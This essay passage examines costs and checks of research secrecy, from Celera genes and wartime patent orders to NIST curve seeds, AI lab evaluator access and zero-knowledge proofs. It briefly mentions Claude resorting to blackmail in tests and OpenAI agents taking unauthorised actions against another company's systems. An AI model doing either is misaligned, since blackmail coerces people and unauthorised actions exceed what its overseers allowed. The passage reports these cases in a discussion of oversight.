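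By 2009, scientists had published an average of 1.2 papers on each Celera gene, compared with 2.1 on each of the other genes first sequenced in 2001. Laboratories used 3 percent of the Celera genes in diagnostic tests, compared with 5.4 percent of the others. But the Celera genes may have been less promising, because the public project had targeted genes of known medical value first.

Williams dealt with this problem in two ways. She followed individual genes over time and found that the number of papers per year rose as soon as a gene became free to use, then stayed higher. She also compared the 1,047 Celera genes that the public project reached in 2002 with the 635 it reached in 2003. Earlier scientific interest in a gene did not predict whether the project reached it in 2002 or 2003, so the extra year of restriction was close to random. Scientists soon published at similar rates on both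 sets, but through 2009 they had linked fewer of the 2003 genes to a human trait. The results were consistent with scientists losing a year of research to the extra year of restriction and never making it up. Overall, she estimated that Celera's restrictions reduced later research and product development by 20 to 30 percent.

Anyone could view Celera's data on these genes on its website or order a free disc, and academics could use the data for non-commercial research. Companies had to pay for access and negotiate a licence for anything they wanted to sell. Williams therefore measured the effect of a fairly mild restriction with a publicly known end date, not the effect of secrecy. Secrecy would probably have reduced research on these genes by more, since scientists can't negotiate over a gene they don't know about or wait for it to become freely available.

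Williams also took Celera's sequencing of the genes as given. The company might never have started sequencing without the prospect of selling access, and its entry may have sped up the public project. Similarly, in dangerous research, if MIRI's researchers avoided thinking about some ideas until they had a private place to discuss them, the ideas that secrecy made possible would have to be weighed against the work it prevented.

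### Inventions the government hid

In the Second World War, the US Patent Office ordered inventors to keep about 11,200 patent applications secret, or about 1 in 25 of all applications. They covered subjects including radar, cryptography and synthetic materials. An inventor who disclosed an invention under such an order could go to prison for two years. The government cancelled nearly all the remaining orders at once at the end of November 1945, so an invention could have been secret for anything from a few months to five years, depending on whether it dated from 1945 or as early as 1940.

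*The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation* (Gross, 2022) used this difference to study how secrecy affected later invention. Among firms outside the wartime research effort, patents kept secret for a long time were less likely to be cited by later patents, and Gross concluded that a generation of follow-up inventions was missing. ITIF's *Fact of the Week* (2019), drawing on an earlier version of the study, reports that secret patents from 1945 received 15 percent more citations than those from 1940. Firms that had received many secrecy orders also moved their patenting into other fields, and the effect lasted until at least 1960, long after the orders had ended.

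Unlike Celera's restrictions, these orders were meant to prevent harm, and they seem to have kept the information from spreading. Gross took new technical terms from the titles of secret patents and found that they rarely appeared in other patents or the wider literature until after the war. He didn't estimate how much harm the secrecy prevented, so his study can't show whether the orders did more good than harm.

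The secrecy in this study also differs from secrecy between colleagues. The orders kept inventions mainly from strangers and competitors, and they took away the inventor's patent rights and often the chance to sell the invention. Some of the missing follow-up work may be due to those losses rather than to ignorance of the inventions. Gross left out the patents of the Manhattan Project, the American programme to build an atomic bomb, so his figures omit the most dangerous inventions of the war.

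His account does support putting an end date on restrictions. Officials could cancel an order when an invention no longer needed protection, but one of them wrote in 1945 that the natural tendency was to "play it safe" and leave it in force. Of the 4,837 orders in one agency's records, only 311 were marked as canceled. Congress passed a peacetime law in 1951 that made each order expire after a year unless an agency renewed it.

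### Inside and outside the fence at Los Alamos

The Manhattan Project is a closer parallel to secrecy between colleagues, because its members were all working on the same problem. General Leslie Groves, who ran it, relied on compartmentalization. J. Robert Oppenheimer, the director of the Los Alamos laboratory, which designed the bomb, set up a weekly colloquium over the objections of Groves and other military leaders. In the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *Innovation Through Teamwork*, the physicist Ben Diven recalls that hundreds of staff members could attend and that Oppenheimer insisted they could discuss everything. The laboratory was still as closed to the outside world as the rest of the project.

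In *Los Alamos From Below*, the physicist Richard Feynman gives an example of how useful talk between teams can be. Before the laboratory opened, his group leader sent him to Chicago to ask each team there about its work. One man described a problem that had stumped his team for three months. Feynman asked why they didn't try it another way, and half an hour later the man had solved it. Nobody could have known beforehand that Feynman needed to hear about that problem or that the team needed to meet him.

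Compartmentalization also nearly caused a disaster at Oak Ridge, the plant that was separating the explosive form of uranium. The staff kept getting a measurement wrong despite instructions from Los Alamos, so the physicist Emilio Segrè insisted on visiting. The Army objected, saying it wanted to keep Los Alamos information in one place. When Segrè got to Oak Ridge, he saw workers wheeling around a tank of uranium solution and learned that they planned to handle the purified uranium the same way.

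The Army officers knew roughly how much material a bomb needed, and they thought the plant was safe because it would never hold that much. They didn't know that in water a far smaller amount could start a lethal reaction. Oppenheimer then sent Feynman to inspect the plant. A colonel wanted him to give the staff safety rules without the physics, but Feynman replied that people couldn't follow the rules unless they understood them. The colonel thought for five minutes and agreed. Once the engineers knew the reason for the rules, they set up their own groups to do the calculations and began to redesign the plant.

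Someone who applies a need-to-know rule has to know what each person's job requires, and the officers at Oak Ridge lacked the fact they needed to work that out.

### Nine problems in three months

Feynman's best-known example concerns the young soldiers who ran the laboratory's punched-card calculating machines. The Army had not told them what the numbers they were processing were for, and they had completed three problems in nine months. Oppenheimer got permission for Feynman to explain the project to them. They became excited, worked at night without supervision, and invented better methods. In the next three months they completed nine problems, nine times their earlier rate.

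Other things had changed as well. The table follows the history by Archer (2021), in *The Los Alamos Computing Facility During the Manhattan Project*.

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| April 1944 | The machines arrive and the first calculation begins |
| November 1944 | The group starts using new machines that can multiply three numbers or divide |
| January 1945 | Feynman replaces Stanley Frankel, who had become absorbed in experimenting with the machines |
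| March 1945 | The group completes no problems |
| Probably April 1945 | The operators learn what the calculations are for |
| April to July 1945 | The group completes 12 problems, working on up to three at once |

The better machines and the new supervisor were in place before the empty month of March, so neither is likely to explain the whole jump. Archer attributes a major part of it to running several problems at once on cards of different colours, which kept the machines from standing idle. If that tripled the output, something else must have tripled it again. The first test of the bomb was also approaching, and a deadline can make people work faster regardless of what they know.

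But Archer also writes that the operators found the more efficient methods after they learned the purpose of their work. People who know what a calculation is for can see which steps are safe to change. Late in the project, the operators noticed that a mistake on one card affected only the cards near it at first, so they recalculated a small batch around the error instead of starting again. Feynman's ninefold increase is therefore too high an estimate of the effect of telling them, but some of the other improvements probably depended on their knowing the purpose.

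Keeping people ignorant seems to do little harm when someone else can write complete instructions for them, but much more when they have to notice problems for themselves, as they do in most research. Defenders of compartmentalization can point out that the atomic bomb worked. Goldberg (1995) argued in *Groves and the Scientists* that Groves saw the scientists' contribution as crucial but as only one of many that the project needed. Most workers at Oak Ridge did their jobs successfully without knowing what they were making.

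Openness inside Los Alamos also carried a risk. Wellerstein notes in *Why spy?* (2015) that Groves's security forces listened to telephone calls and read letters but caught no spies there. One of the spies they missed was Klaus Fuchs, who took secrets to Santa Fe in a car that he once lent to his friend Feynman. A stricter rule on sharing information might not have stopped Fuchs, a physicist who needed many of those secrets for his job, but it could have limited what he learned about other people's work.

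### A model in which hearing less helps

The philosopher Kevin Zollman argued in 2007 that a scientific community is sometimes more reliable when its members hear less about each other's results. He used a model by the economists Venkatesh Bala and Sanjeev Goyal, which *How to Beat Science and Influence People* (2018) illustrates with doctors choosing between two treatments. The old treatment works half the time, and everyone knows this. The new one works slightly more often, but the doctors don't know whether it is better or worse. Each doctor starts with some degree of belief, between 0 and 1, that the new treatment is better. The model then repeats three steps:

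1. Each doctor gives her patients the treatment she currently thinks is better.
2. She shares her results with her neighbours, meaning the doctors she has a link to.
3. Each doctor uses Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, to update her belief from her own results and her neighbours'.

The doctors usually end up agreeing, and they are right if they all come to prefer the new treatment. But if they all come to prefer the old one, nobody tries the new one again, so no further evidence about it appears and the mistake is permanent.

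An example with invented numbers shows how sharing can cause that mistake. Suppose the new treatment works 60 percent of the time, but the doctors know only that the figure is either 60 or 40. Carla and David each think there is a 60 percent chance that the new treatment is better, and all the other doctors prefer the old one. Carla and David each try the new treatment on ten patients. Six of David's patients recover but, by bad luck, only three of Carla's do. Each recovery multiplies the odds in favour of the new treatment by 1.5, and each failure divides them by 1.5.

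| | Carla's belief afterwards | David's belief afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| They share their results | 40% | 40% |
| They don't share their results | 23% | 77% |

If they share, both give up on the new treatment, and nobody is left to discover that it works. If they don't, David keeps testing it, and he will probably become more confident and win over his neighbours. Zollman found that communities with few links were more likely to reach the right answer because a run of unlucky results didn't reach everyone at once. They also took longer, since good results spread slowly too.

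Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor ran the model with a wider range of values in *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (2017) and found that the advantage of sparse networks mostly disappeared. The advantage holds when the problem is hard, with few researchers, little data in each round and a small difference between the options. With more data, misleading results are rare. In the example, the chance that fewer than half of the patients recover on the better treatment is 17 percent with ten patients but only about 2 percent with a hundred. Rosenstock and colleagues concluded that only results that hold across a range of values should guide real communities, and called decreasing connectivity "a robustly poor recommendation".

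Zollman's result may hold for some AI safety research, as someone who favours secrecy might argue, because it is done by small groups working on new and difficult problems with few experiments to go on. But a group's members can't easily tell whether the result holds for them, and speed matters a great deal to people who believe, as MIRI did, that they have little time.

### Why a missing link is not a secret

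Even where the model shows that fewer links help, it doesn't support secrecy. All the doctors know that both treatments exist and can try the new one, whereas a colleague who has never heard of a method can't test it. The benefit comes from David continuing to work on an unpopular option, and a group can arrange that openly by asking someone to keep working on it whatever the others find.

In the model, which links are missing also doesn't depend on the results. Real researchers decide what to withhold based on what they found, and this can mislead their colleagues. Suppose Carla tests a method that works 60 percent of the time, in batches of ten trials. She thinks such an effective method would be dangerous in the wrong hands, so she reports only the batches with five or fewer successes. Her colleagues see an average of about 4.4 successes in ten and conclude that the method is worse than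 the old one. They would have been better off hearing nothing from her. If they know she hides her best results, they can correct for it, but they then also know roughly what she is hiding.

Secrecy can also make people doubt the results that their colleagues share. *Ignorance in Social Networks* (2023) reports simulations in which researchers give less weight to evidence from their neighbours, and the community takes longer to reach the truth as a result. If a group discovers one secret and starts to doubt everything the person who kept it says, it loses much more than one result. But the simulations assume the mistrust and don't show how much of it a secret would cause.

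### Costs that leave no record

Williams's measurement of lost work is the best, because her comparison of genes released a year apart is close to an experiment. It can roughly guide the test that compares the harm a restriction prevents with the harm it causes. In the earlier example, the researcher estimated the loss from slower work at 5 units. If withholding her result reduced later work on it by 20 to 30 percent, as Celera's restrictions did, her estimate would fit follow-up research that would have been worth about 17 to 25 units without secrecy. If secrecy stopped all such research by her colleagues, the loss would be its full value.

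Researchers have also measured fairly well how often geneticists refuse each other's requests. Later evidence doesn't rely on memory. For *Data sharing statements*, researchers emailed 419 authors who had promised in clinical papers to provide their data on request. Of these, 43 were able or willing to share it without conditions, and another 49 would share it with conditions. Many of the rest never answered, perhaps out of neglect as often as secrecy.

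Lost trust is much harder to measure. The surveys asked scientists only once whether withholding had harmed their relationships, and the experiments on knowledge hiding used students who barely knew each other. No study cited here followed a research group before and after it began keeping dangerous results from its own members. Colleagues may take years to find out what someone hid from them, and longer to forgive it, so such a study would have to follow them for years.

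Errors that nobody caught are harder still to count. The 28 percent of geneticists who couldn't confirm a published result were prevented from checking it, but the survey can't show how many of those results were wrong, so the number of surviving errors could be small or large. The danger at Oak Ridge is on record only because Segrè insisted on a visit that Army policy forbade. If he hadn't gone and no accident had happened, compartmentalization would have seemed harmless.

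Williams and Gross could do their work only because the restrictions they studied ended and left records. If a secret is permanent, researchers have nothing to compare. A group weighing its own restrictions will therefore have some idea of the delay they cause but almost no idea of the mistakes they prevent colleagues from correcting, and it may be tempted to count the unknown harms as zero. It could estimate a few of them by sharing old secrets with all its members once the danger has passed, then asking those who had been left out what they would have used and what errors they would have pointed out.

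## Whether colleagues can check that a restriction is honest

A group can learn what harm its past secrecy did by releasing the information it withheld, but a colleague facing a new restriction wants to know now whether the danger is real. He can't see the evidence, and a researcher protecting her next paper would give him the same reason as one protecting the public.

The US National Security Agency (NSA) supplied unexplained numbers for two public cryptography standards. It acted innocently in one case and almost certainly not in the other, but for years outsiders could not reliably tell which was which.

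### Seeds without an explanation

In 2000 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a set of elliptic curves, equations that computers use to sign messages and secure web traffic. Cook (2026) explains in *Cloud of suspicion lifted from NIST curves* that each has the form *y*² = *x*³ − 3*x* + *b*, calculated modulo a large prime number. Nearly any value of *b* seems safe, but in principle someone could choose one that made the encryption easy to break. NIST therefore derived *b* from a "seed", an arbitrary string of 20 bytes, using a hash function, which turns any input into a short fingerprint and is practically impossible to reverse. The NSA supplied the seeds without saying where they came from.

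The hash prevented the NSA from choosing a weak *b* and working back to a seed for it. But the agency could still have tried one seed after another until one produced a weak curve. In *Seed values for NIST curves*, a 2013 message to a cryptography mailing list, Nemo pointed out that designers usually avoid suspicion by starting from obviously unplanned numbers, such as the square root of 2.

Even that precaution leaves some freedom, as *How to manipulate curve standards* (2015) showed in assessing what sabotage would require. SafeCurves, a website that rates curves, includes questions about why the designers of one rival family used π and e and chose one hash function over another. Twenty yes-or-no choices like these, each easy to defend, give 2²⁰ possible curves, or about a million. If one curve in a million had a weakness known only to the designer, she would have about a 65 percent chance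 of finding a weak curve among them. SafeCurves called NIST's widely used P-256 curve "manipulatable" because nobody had explained its seed.

Suspicion grew after Edward Snowden leaked NSA documents in 2013. The security expert Bruce Schneier said he no longer trusted the constants, and people who tried to reproduce their selection failed, according to IamTheRealMike's *Are the NIST Standard Elliptic Curves Back-doored?* In 2014 the cryptographer Daniel Bernstein asked Jerry Solinas, the NSA employee who had produced the seeds, about them. Solinas replied that he had hashed a joke sentence but had forgotten the wording. Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026) quotes him recalling something like "Give Bob and Jerry a raise". Bob, who had written the code, didn't remember the wording either.

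Solinas died in early 2023. Later that year the cryptography engineer Filippo Valsorda offered a bounty for the answer, and a team at Anthropic claimed it in October 2026. Valsorda (2026) reports in *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed* that Solinas's program fed the current time into an ordinary random number generator, then tried the output 20 bytes at a time until it got a valid curve. He never used a joke sentence. Solinas had acted in good faith but misremembered his method, so anyone who had disproved his story earlier would have seemed to catch him lying.

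Valsorda also estimated how many options the NSA had for cheating. If it could have picked any of the roughly 63 million seconds in 1997 and 1998, and any of the first 16 suitable curves that followed, it had about a billion options. A method Bernstein and Tanja Lange had described for planting a weakness needed about 2⁷⁰, a trillion times as many. A billion options would still be enough to find a weakness that affected one curve in a million, but cryptographers would have had to miss such a common weakness in 25 years of searching. The program also found roughly twice as many valid seeds as NIST published, and nobody knows why the others were skipped.

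Anthropic noted that most researchers had trusted the curves anyway, but Cook thought suspicion had still held back their use. Robinson (2026), in *A Good Day for Cryptography*, wrote that doubt of this kind "chips away at trust". Valsorda now recommends the curves over their main rival, though he noted that new signatures designed to resist quantum computers are about to replace them.

### The standard with a back door

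Dual_EC_DRBG was a standardized method of generating the random numbers that computers need to make secret keys. The standard contained two constants, the points *P* and *Q* on an elliptic curve, with no explanation of their origin. At each step, the generator uses a secret number *s* to output a number based on *sQ* and derives its next secret number from *sP*. Someone who knows a number *d* such that *P* = *dQ* can recover *sQ* from the output, multiply it by *d* to get *sP*, and predict all the generator's later output.

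Cryptographers pointed out in 2007 that whoever chose the points could know such a number, but they couldn't show that anyone did. After the Snowden leaks, most of them concluded that the NSA knew it, and Cook states as fact that the agency put in a back door.

Outsiders could describe exactly how a back door in the generator would work, while the weakness in the curves was only hypothetical. This difference correctly suggested that the generator was the more suspect of the two, but it wasn't proof, because an honest designer could also have chosen *P* and *Q* carelessly and thrown away her notes. Once people believed that the NSA had sabotaged one standard, they had good reason to be more suspicious of its silence about the other, so the agency's dishonesty damaged trust in its honest work too.

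A public comment to NIST (2015) on its signature standard asked for full documentation and justification of any seeds. Solinas could have provided that in 1997 by writing it down when he started his program.

### Safety research behind closed doors

AI safety researchers outside the big companies also have trouble telling why their colleagues inside withhold research. In 2025 one of them asked current and former employees what their companies published. He came to believe confidently that the leading companies kept some safety research to themselves, but he was much less confident about why. He thought most of it probably went unpublished because papers take time to write and many results are too minor to be worth the effort. But he could also imagine companies hoarding safety methods to advertise their products as safer than a rival's, or hiding results that might bring bad publicity or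 regulation. He excluded methods for bypassing a model's safeguards, which he thought companies could reasonably keep secret.

The accounts he collected fit several explanations. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind was delaying "strategic" papers on generative AI by six months. Former researchers told the newspaper that the company had become wary of papers that might help competitors or make its Gemini models look bad. A company worried about misuse might impose the same delay. At Anthropic, a senior researcher said that staff were generally free to publish but weighed how useful a paper would be against the work of writing it.

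A company could sometimes have both motives for withholding the same result. One reader pointed out that much of the companies' safety research concerns scalable oversight, meaning ways for people to supervise AI systems on tasks too hard to check unaided. This research also makes models more useful, so a company might withhold it to slow a dangerous race or to get ahead of its competitors. Another reader regretted that newspapers had attacked Anthropic for publishing tests in which its model Claude resorted to blackmail. A company that withheld the same finding would have avoided the criticism.

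### Who edits the evaluator's report

Outside evaluators test a company's AI models and report on the dangers so that others don't have to take the company's word. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence" days later. But in October, Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) cited two people familiar with the talks who said both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish.

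The companies feared that evaluators working inside their offices would learn trade secrets and take them to rivals. They discussed having employees watch the evaluators, and barring anyone embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. These fears are reasonable, since an evaluator with an employee's access learns much of what an employee knows. But a third person told Reuters that what a company regards as crucial intellectual property can overlap with what readers need to judge a model's risk.

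Stan (2026), in *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says*, gives the companies' replies. Anthropic said that evaluators it had worked with before chose their own methods and decided what to publish, but that it kept a right to approve reports from new firms while they learned how its models work. OpenAI said that it didn't want to approve whole reports, that it usually removed confidential details, and that evaluators could say so when the cuts were large. One source said Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had already moved on by 8 October.

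Radar Digital's *OpenAI and Anthropic sought control over AI audits* (2026) describes an earlier example of such cuts, in a report by two independent groups, METR and Redwood Research, on OpenAI agents that had taken unauthorised actions against another company's systems. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI and saw more than a thousand records of what the agents had done. OpenAI could remove non-public information, and the groups also changed the report's structure, emphasis and tone after OpenAI commented on it. They stated that they had left out nothing relevant to their conclusions apart from the exclusions they had marked.

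Marking the cuts helps, because readers then know that material was removed and that someone outside the company has seen it. Nobody can mark a change of emphasis, so it is less clear how readers should allow for one.

### Letting a few people look

The most obvious remedy is to show the result in confidence to an outsider who has nothing to gain from hiding it. Colleagues then rely on the reviewer's good intentions and judgement of the danger instead of the researcher's, and the researcher has to trust the reviewer's discretion. Several proposals work this way, including Navaie's requirement that a safety reviewer unconnected with the study approve each restriction. Montreal AI Ethics Institute's *Publication Norms for Responsible AI* (2020) suggested panels of outside experts, along with a record of the papers they rejected as too risky.

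A reviewer can test whether a restriction is honest without seeing everything that is withheld. Suppose a company withholds 40 results as dangerous, but 10 of them are only embarrassing. If a reviewer examines 5 of the 40 at random, she has a 78 percent chance of finding at least one of the 10 without seeing the other 35 results. This works only if the company gives her a complete list of the withheld results and lets her choose the sample.

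The reviewer must also be independent. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic pays the firm whose evaluators work inside Anthropic, and that it admitted pooled or government funding would be better. A letter backed by the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton set conditions for such arrangements, according to The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic open their doors, watchdogs want full access* (2026).

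A researcher can instead share the result with a vetted group of specialists, as Breit's committee did with sensitive papers on fission. The specialists can check her reasoning and build on her work, so they no longer have to take her competence or judgement on trust. But she has to trust every one of them to keep the result secret. For the table, each member is assumed to have a 30 percent chance of spotting a particular mistake and a 99 percent chance of keeping the secret, all independently.

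| Members | Chance that someone spots the mistake | Chance that nobody leaks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 99% |
| 5 | 83% | 95% |
| 10 | 97% | 90% |
| 20 | 99.9% | 82% |

Going from one member to five raises the chance of catching the mistake by 53 percentage points and lowers the chance of keeping the secret by 4. Going from 10 to 20 raises the first by only about 3 points and lowers the second by 9. A small group therefore provides most of the benefit of checking with a small part of the risk, provided its members don't all think alike. The man at the next desk gains less if he isn't in the group, since he has to trust several people he didn't choose, and he may not be much reassured if she picked only her friends.

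### Sealing a result and opening it later

Scientists have long been able to prove that they knew something without revealing it. To protect his priority, Robert Hooke published his law of springs as an anagram in 1676 and gave the solution two years later. A researcher who can protect her priority this way can no longer claim that she is hiding a result to get credit for it.

The modern version uses a hash function, which computes a short fingerprint of a file. The researcher writes her result in a file and publishes the fingerprint with the date. When she releases the file, anyone can check that it has the same fingerprint. Nobody can work back from the fingerprint to the file, and she can't later produce a different file that matches. If her secret is one of a few hundred known methods, though, a rival could hash each one and see which matches. She prevents this by adding a long string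 of random characters to the file before she hashes it.

She could also include her reasons for withholding the result and the conditions under which she would release it. Suppose she writes in March that a technique is dangerous until developers have fixed a weakness, and they fix it in June. If she is still silent the following year and has started a company that uses the technique, her colleagues can compare what she wrote with what she did. Anthropic and OpenAI could do something similar with the cryptographic weaknesses they have announced but not described.

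Colleagues have only a researcher's promise until she opens her sealed file. Opening it lets them check what she knew and thought when she sealed it, but doesn't show that her result is correct or that the danger was real. She could also seal two contradictory predictions and open only the one that came true, so colleagues should insist that she number her sealed files and open all of them.

### Proving a claim without revealing it

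A stronger tool is the zero-knowledge proof, which cryptographers invented in the 1980s. It convinces other people that a statement is true without revealing why. According to Bischoff's *Why mathematicians are hiding research results in zero-knowledge proofs*, anyone with a proof that others could verify can turn it into a zero-knowledge proof.

Suppose the researcher says she has a secret way to tell apart two powders that look identical to everyone else. Her colleague doubts it. He puts the powders in two vials and remembers which is which. Then they repeat these steps:

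1. He tosses a coin, out of her sight, to decide which vial to hand her.
2. She tests the powder and says which one it is.
3. He checks her answer against the coin.

If she has the method, she is right every time. If she is bluffing, she can only guess, so she passes each round with probability one half. By guessing, she would pass 10 rounds in a row about once in a thousand attempts, and 20 about once in a million. If she passes all 20, he has very good reason to believe her, but he has learned nothing about her method, because he already knew the right answer to each question.

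He could also cheat by handing her an unknown powder and learning from her answer what it was. Cryptographers design real protocols so that even a dishonest questioner learns nothing extra.

Programmers can now prove that they ran almost any calculation correctly without revealing the secret inputs or answering questions from whoever checks the proof. Trail of Bits' *We beat Google's zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* (2026) illustrates this with a program that adds two secret numbers. The user publishes the total, 5, with a proof that the program ran correctly. Anyone can then verify that the numbers add up to 5 without learning whether they were 2 and 3 or 1 and 4.

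### Google's hidden circuits

In March 2026, researchers at Google and elsewhere used such a proof for a new and possibly dangerous result. They had designed quantum circuits (sequences of operations for a quantum computer) that would break the elliptic curve cryptography protecting Bitcoin with far fewer resources than earlier designs. No existing quantum computer is nearly large enough to run them. In *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities*, Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues (2026) argued that owners of cryptocurrency needed to know how close the threat was, but that publishing the circuits could help attackers. They also recognised that an alarming estimate without evidence could itself damage confidence in the currencies.

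Google's researchers therefore wrote a program that takes a secret circuit and tests its central calculation on about 9,000 random inputs. They published a proof that their circuit had passed, along with the circuit's fingerprint. The test inputs were derived from the circuit itself. Like the colleague's coin, this kept Google from choosing inputs it knew its circuit would handle correctly. A circuit that failed on 1 percent of inputs would have almost no chance of passing. One that failed on 0.1 percent would pass about once in 8,300 attempts, so a cheat could keep making trivial changes to the circuit until it passed, much as the NSA could have kept trying seeds. Such a low failure rate wouldn't matter here, because an attacker's circuit only needs to work on most inputs.

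With the proof, colleagues no longer had to trust the researchers' competence or their honesty about what they had built. But within weeks, Keegan Ryan of the security firm Trail of Bits found bugs in Google's program and used them to forge a proof of a better circuit. His circuit supposedly contained no Toffoli gates, the resource-intensive operations that such a calculation requires. Google fixed the program, and its own claims were unaffected. Trail of Bits concluded that such proofs "redistribute" trust from scientific experts to programming languages, compilers and cryptographers. Ryan could find the bugs only because Google had published the checking program.

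Google's circuits stayed secret for about two months. *Google's Secret Quantum Circuits for Breaking ECC Reproduced and Improved* (Ivezic, 2026) reports that André Schrottenloher, a researcher in France, then published circuits that nearly matched Google's on size and needed fewer gates. *Sub-900-Qubit secp256k1 Circuit Within Google's Bound* (Ivezic, 2026) reports that a much smaller circuit existed by October. In the table, the number of qubits measures how large a quantum computer the calculation needs.

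| Circuit | Date (2026) | Qubits | Toffoli gates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's smaller circuit, hidden | March | 1,175 | 2.7 million |
| Ryan's forgery | April | 1,164 | 0 (falsely) |
| Schrottenloher's smaller circuit, published | June | 1,192 | 2.4 million |
| Later published circuit | October | 893 | Within Google's limit |

Bischoff wrote in Scientific American that the secrecy had backfired because the first version of the proof could also support false claims, other researchers couldn't use the hidden knowledge, and the method soon came out anyway. She wrote that this took a few days, but it took longer. Craig Gidney, who had found the improvement at Google, wrote in *The French have the Quantum Circuits* (2026) that the team never expected the secret to last the year. He explained that the method came out because the main ideas were in the team's earlier papers, which Schrottenloher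 had read.

Gidney thought such proofs would fail in other cases too. Announcing a secret solution attracts people to the problem, and in a field as small as quantum computing, that could multiply the number working on it a hundredfold. Someone had already started a public contest to improve on the circuits. Knowing that a solution exists also makes it easier to find. And if there were working quantum computers, criminals would know from the proof whom to threaten for the method. A zero-knowledge proof can't avoid these problems because it reveals that the result exists, so it suits results whose existence is harmless to reveal and whose details are hard to work out.

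The proof also couldn't show why Google had hidden the circuits. Justin Drake, one of the paper's authors, said that people should now expect researchers to hold back the best algorithms. *How zero-knowledge proofs make quantum circuits "private"* quotes him listing moral reasons, commercial reasons and government pressure as likely causes. A proof would look the same in each case. Ryan, who had studied Google's proof closely enough to forge one, wrote that he couldn't judge whether hiding the circuits was justified without knowing what they were. Gidney, who did know, wrote "We should just publish openly" about two months after the proof came out.

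## Who should decide what other researchers may know

Even researchers who have seen all the evidence, as Gidney had, can disagree about whether to release it, so somebody has to make the final decision. That could be the discoverer, everyone who knows about the discovery, an outside committee or a government, and each tends to go wrong in a different way.

### When any one person can release a result

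Suppose ten researchers know of a result that would do more harm than good if it spread. They all mean well, but each decides independently and has a 10 percent chance of wrongly concluding that she should release it. The chance that all ten hold back is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 percent, so the chance that somebody releases it is about 65 percent. With 30 researchers, it is about 96 percent. The outcome depends on the researcher who is least worried, even if everyone else judges the danger correctly.

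Three Oxford researchers, Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg, named this problem the unilateralist's curse in 2016. In one of their examples, scientists working on an HIV vaccine accidentally create an airborne form of the virus. Most of them think publishing would be too risky, but one thinks it would help people prepare defences. He mentions the discovery at a conference, and the details soon become widely known.

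Conjecture's calculation about leaks used the same formula, but it concerned people who reveal information by accident or break a promise, whereas the man at the conference thought he was doing the right thing. A group that picked its members for discretion and good intentions would still have this problem, because it comes from honest differences in judgement.

Bostrom and his colleagues suggested several remedies. The people who know the result can share their evidence and arguments before anyone acts, since they may disagree only because they know different things. A researcher who can't talk to the others can still take account of her position. Suppose half of all such results are dangerous, and each researcher independently judges them correctly 90 percent of the time. When she thinks a result is safe, she is right 90 percent of the time. If she then learns that two equally good judges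 thought it dangerous, the chance that it is safe drops to 10 percent.

Secrecy makes this second remedy hard to use. If nobody else has published the result, others may have found it and decided not to publish, or they may never have found it. Knowing which is true would give a researcher good evidence about the danger, but anyone who found the result and kept quiet has hidden that evidence from her.

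The third remedy is to follow a rule the group has agreed on, such as a vote, even when one disagrees with the outcome. The table shows how the choice of rule affects a group of ten, assuming each member has a 10 percent chance of wrongly wanting to release a dangerous result and the same chance of wrongly wanting to hide a harmless one.

| Members who must agree to a release | Chance that a dangerous result gets out | Chance that a harmless result stays secret |
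|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65% | Almost none |
| 2 | 26% | Almost none |
| 6 | 0.01% | 0.2% |
| 9 | Almost none | 26% |
| 10 | Almost none | 65% |

Conjecture required every member of a secret project to agree before the project could become private, as in the bottom row. This rule keeps the least worried member from making the change alone, but it lets the most worried member block it. In this calculation, a majority vote does far better than either extreme.

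Real votes would do less well, because colleagues who read the same papers tend to make the same mistakes. If a faulty argument for publishing convinces all of them in 5 percent of the cases where a result is dangerous, a majority will release at least 5 percent of dangerous results, however many people vote. Colleagues may also share an interest. Ten employees who own shares in their company could easily agree that evidence against its product is too dangerous to publish, and the one who publishes it anyway might be the only one thinking clearly. A vote among ten people also requires all ten to know the secret, which a researcher who fears leaks is trying to avoid.

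### Deferring to the most worried person

AI safety researchers have argued about how far they should defer to colleagues who are more worried than they are. Some use the word "exfohazard" for information that is safe for individuals to know but dangerous if widely known, such as an insight into making AI more capable. The online post *Don’t Share Information Exfohazardous on Others’ AI-Risk Models* proposes that researchers keep quiet about what a colleague considers dangerous, even when they think the worry is absurd.

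The post starts by noting that researchers disagree so deeply about the risks of AI that one person's view can look ridiculous to another. Somebody is probably close to the truth, but nobody knows who. If everyone repeats whatever seems harmless to them, either dangerous information will leak, because most people don't believe the researcher who is right about it, or researchers will stop confiding in anyone who doesn't already agree with them.

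The author limits the rule by exempting anyone who already knew the information or later discovers it through their own research. Otherwise, a stranger could declare that birds are an exfohazard, and anyone who heard would have to stop talking about birds for the rest of their life. Under the limited rule, telling someone a secret doesn't make them any more likely to spread it than they were before.

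One reader took the post to mean something much stronger. Suppose Alice tells him about her research, and Bob, who has nothing to do with it, thinks it is dangerous. The reader asked why he should defer to Bob when some people think "everything under the sun" is exfohazardous. His objection is serious. If a field has 200 researchers, and each wrongly worries about 1 percent of harmless results, at least one of them will object to about 87 percent of those results. Giving each researcher a veto would therefore block most harmless results, even if every researcher seemed quite reasonable.

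The author meant instead that only the person who passed on the information may restrict it, so Alice can bind the reader to secrecy but Bob can't. The reader accepted this version and restated it with a date: he must not repeat something he was told in confidence until the time he would have learned it anyway. Another participant worked out that if someone would have found the idea himself a week later, the person who told him could ask for only a week's silence.

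In this form, the rule could help the researcher who is worried about the experiment. The man at the next desk may be competent, well-meaning and discreet but disagree with her about what is dangerous. His view of danger was the hardest of the four qualities for her to assess. If he follows the rule, she doesn't need to assess it, because he can tell her that her fear is silly and still keep quiet about the experiment.

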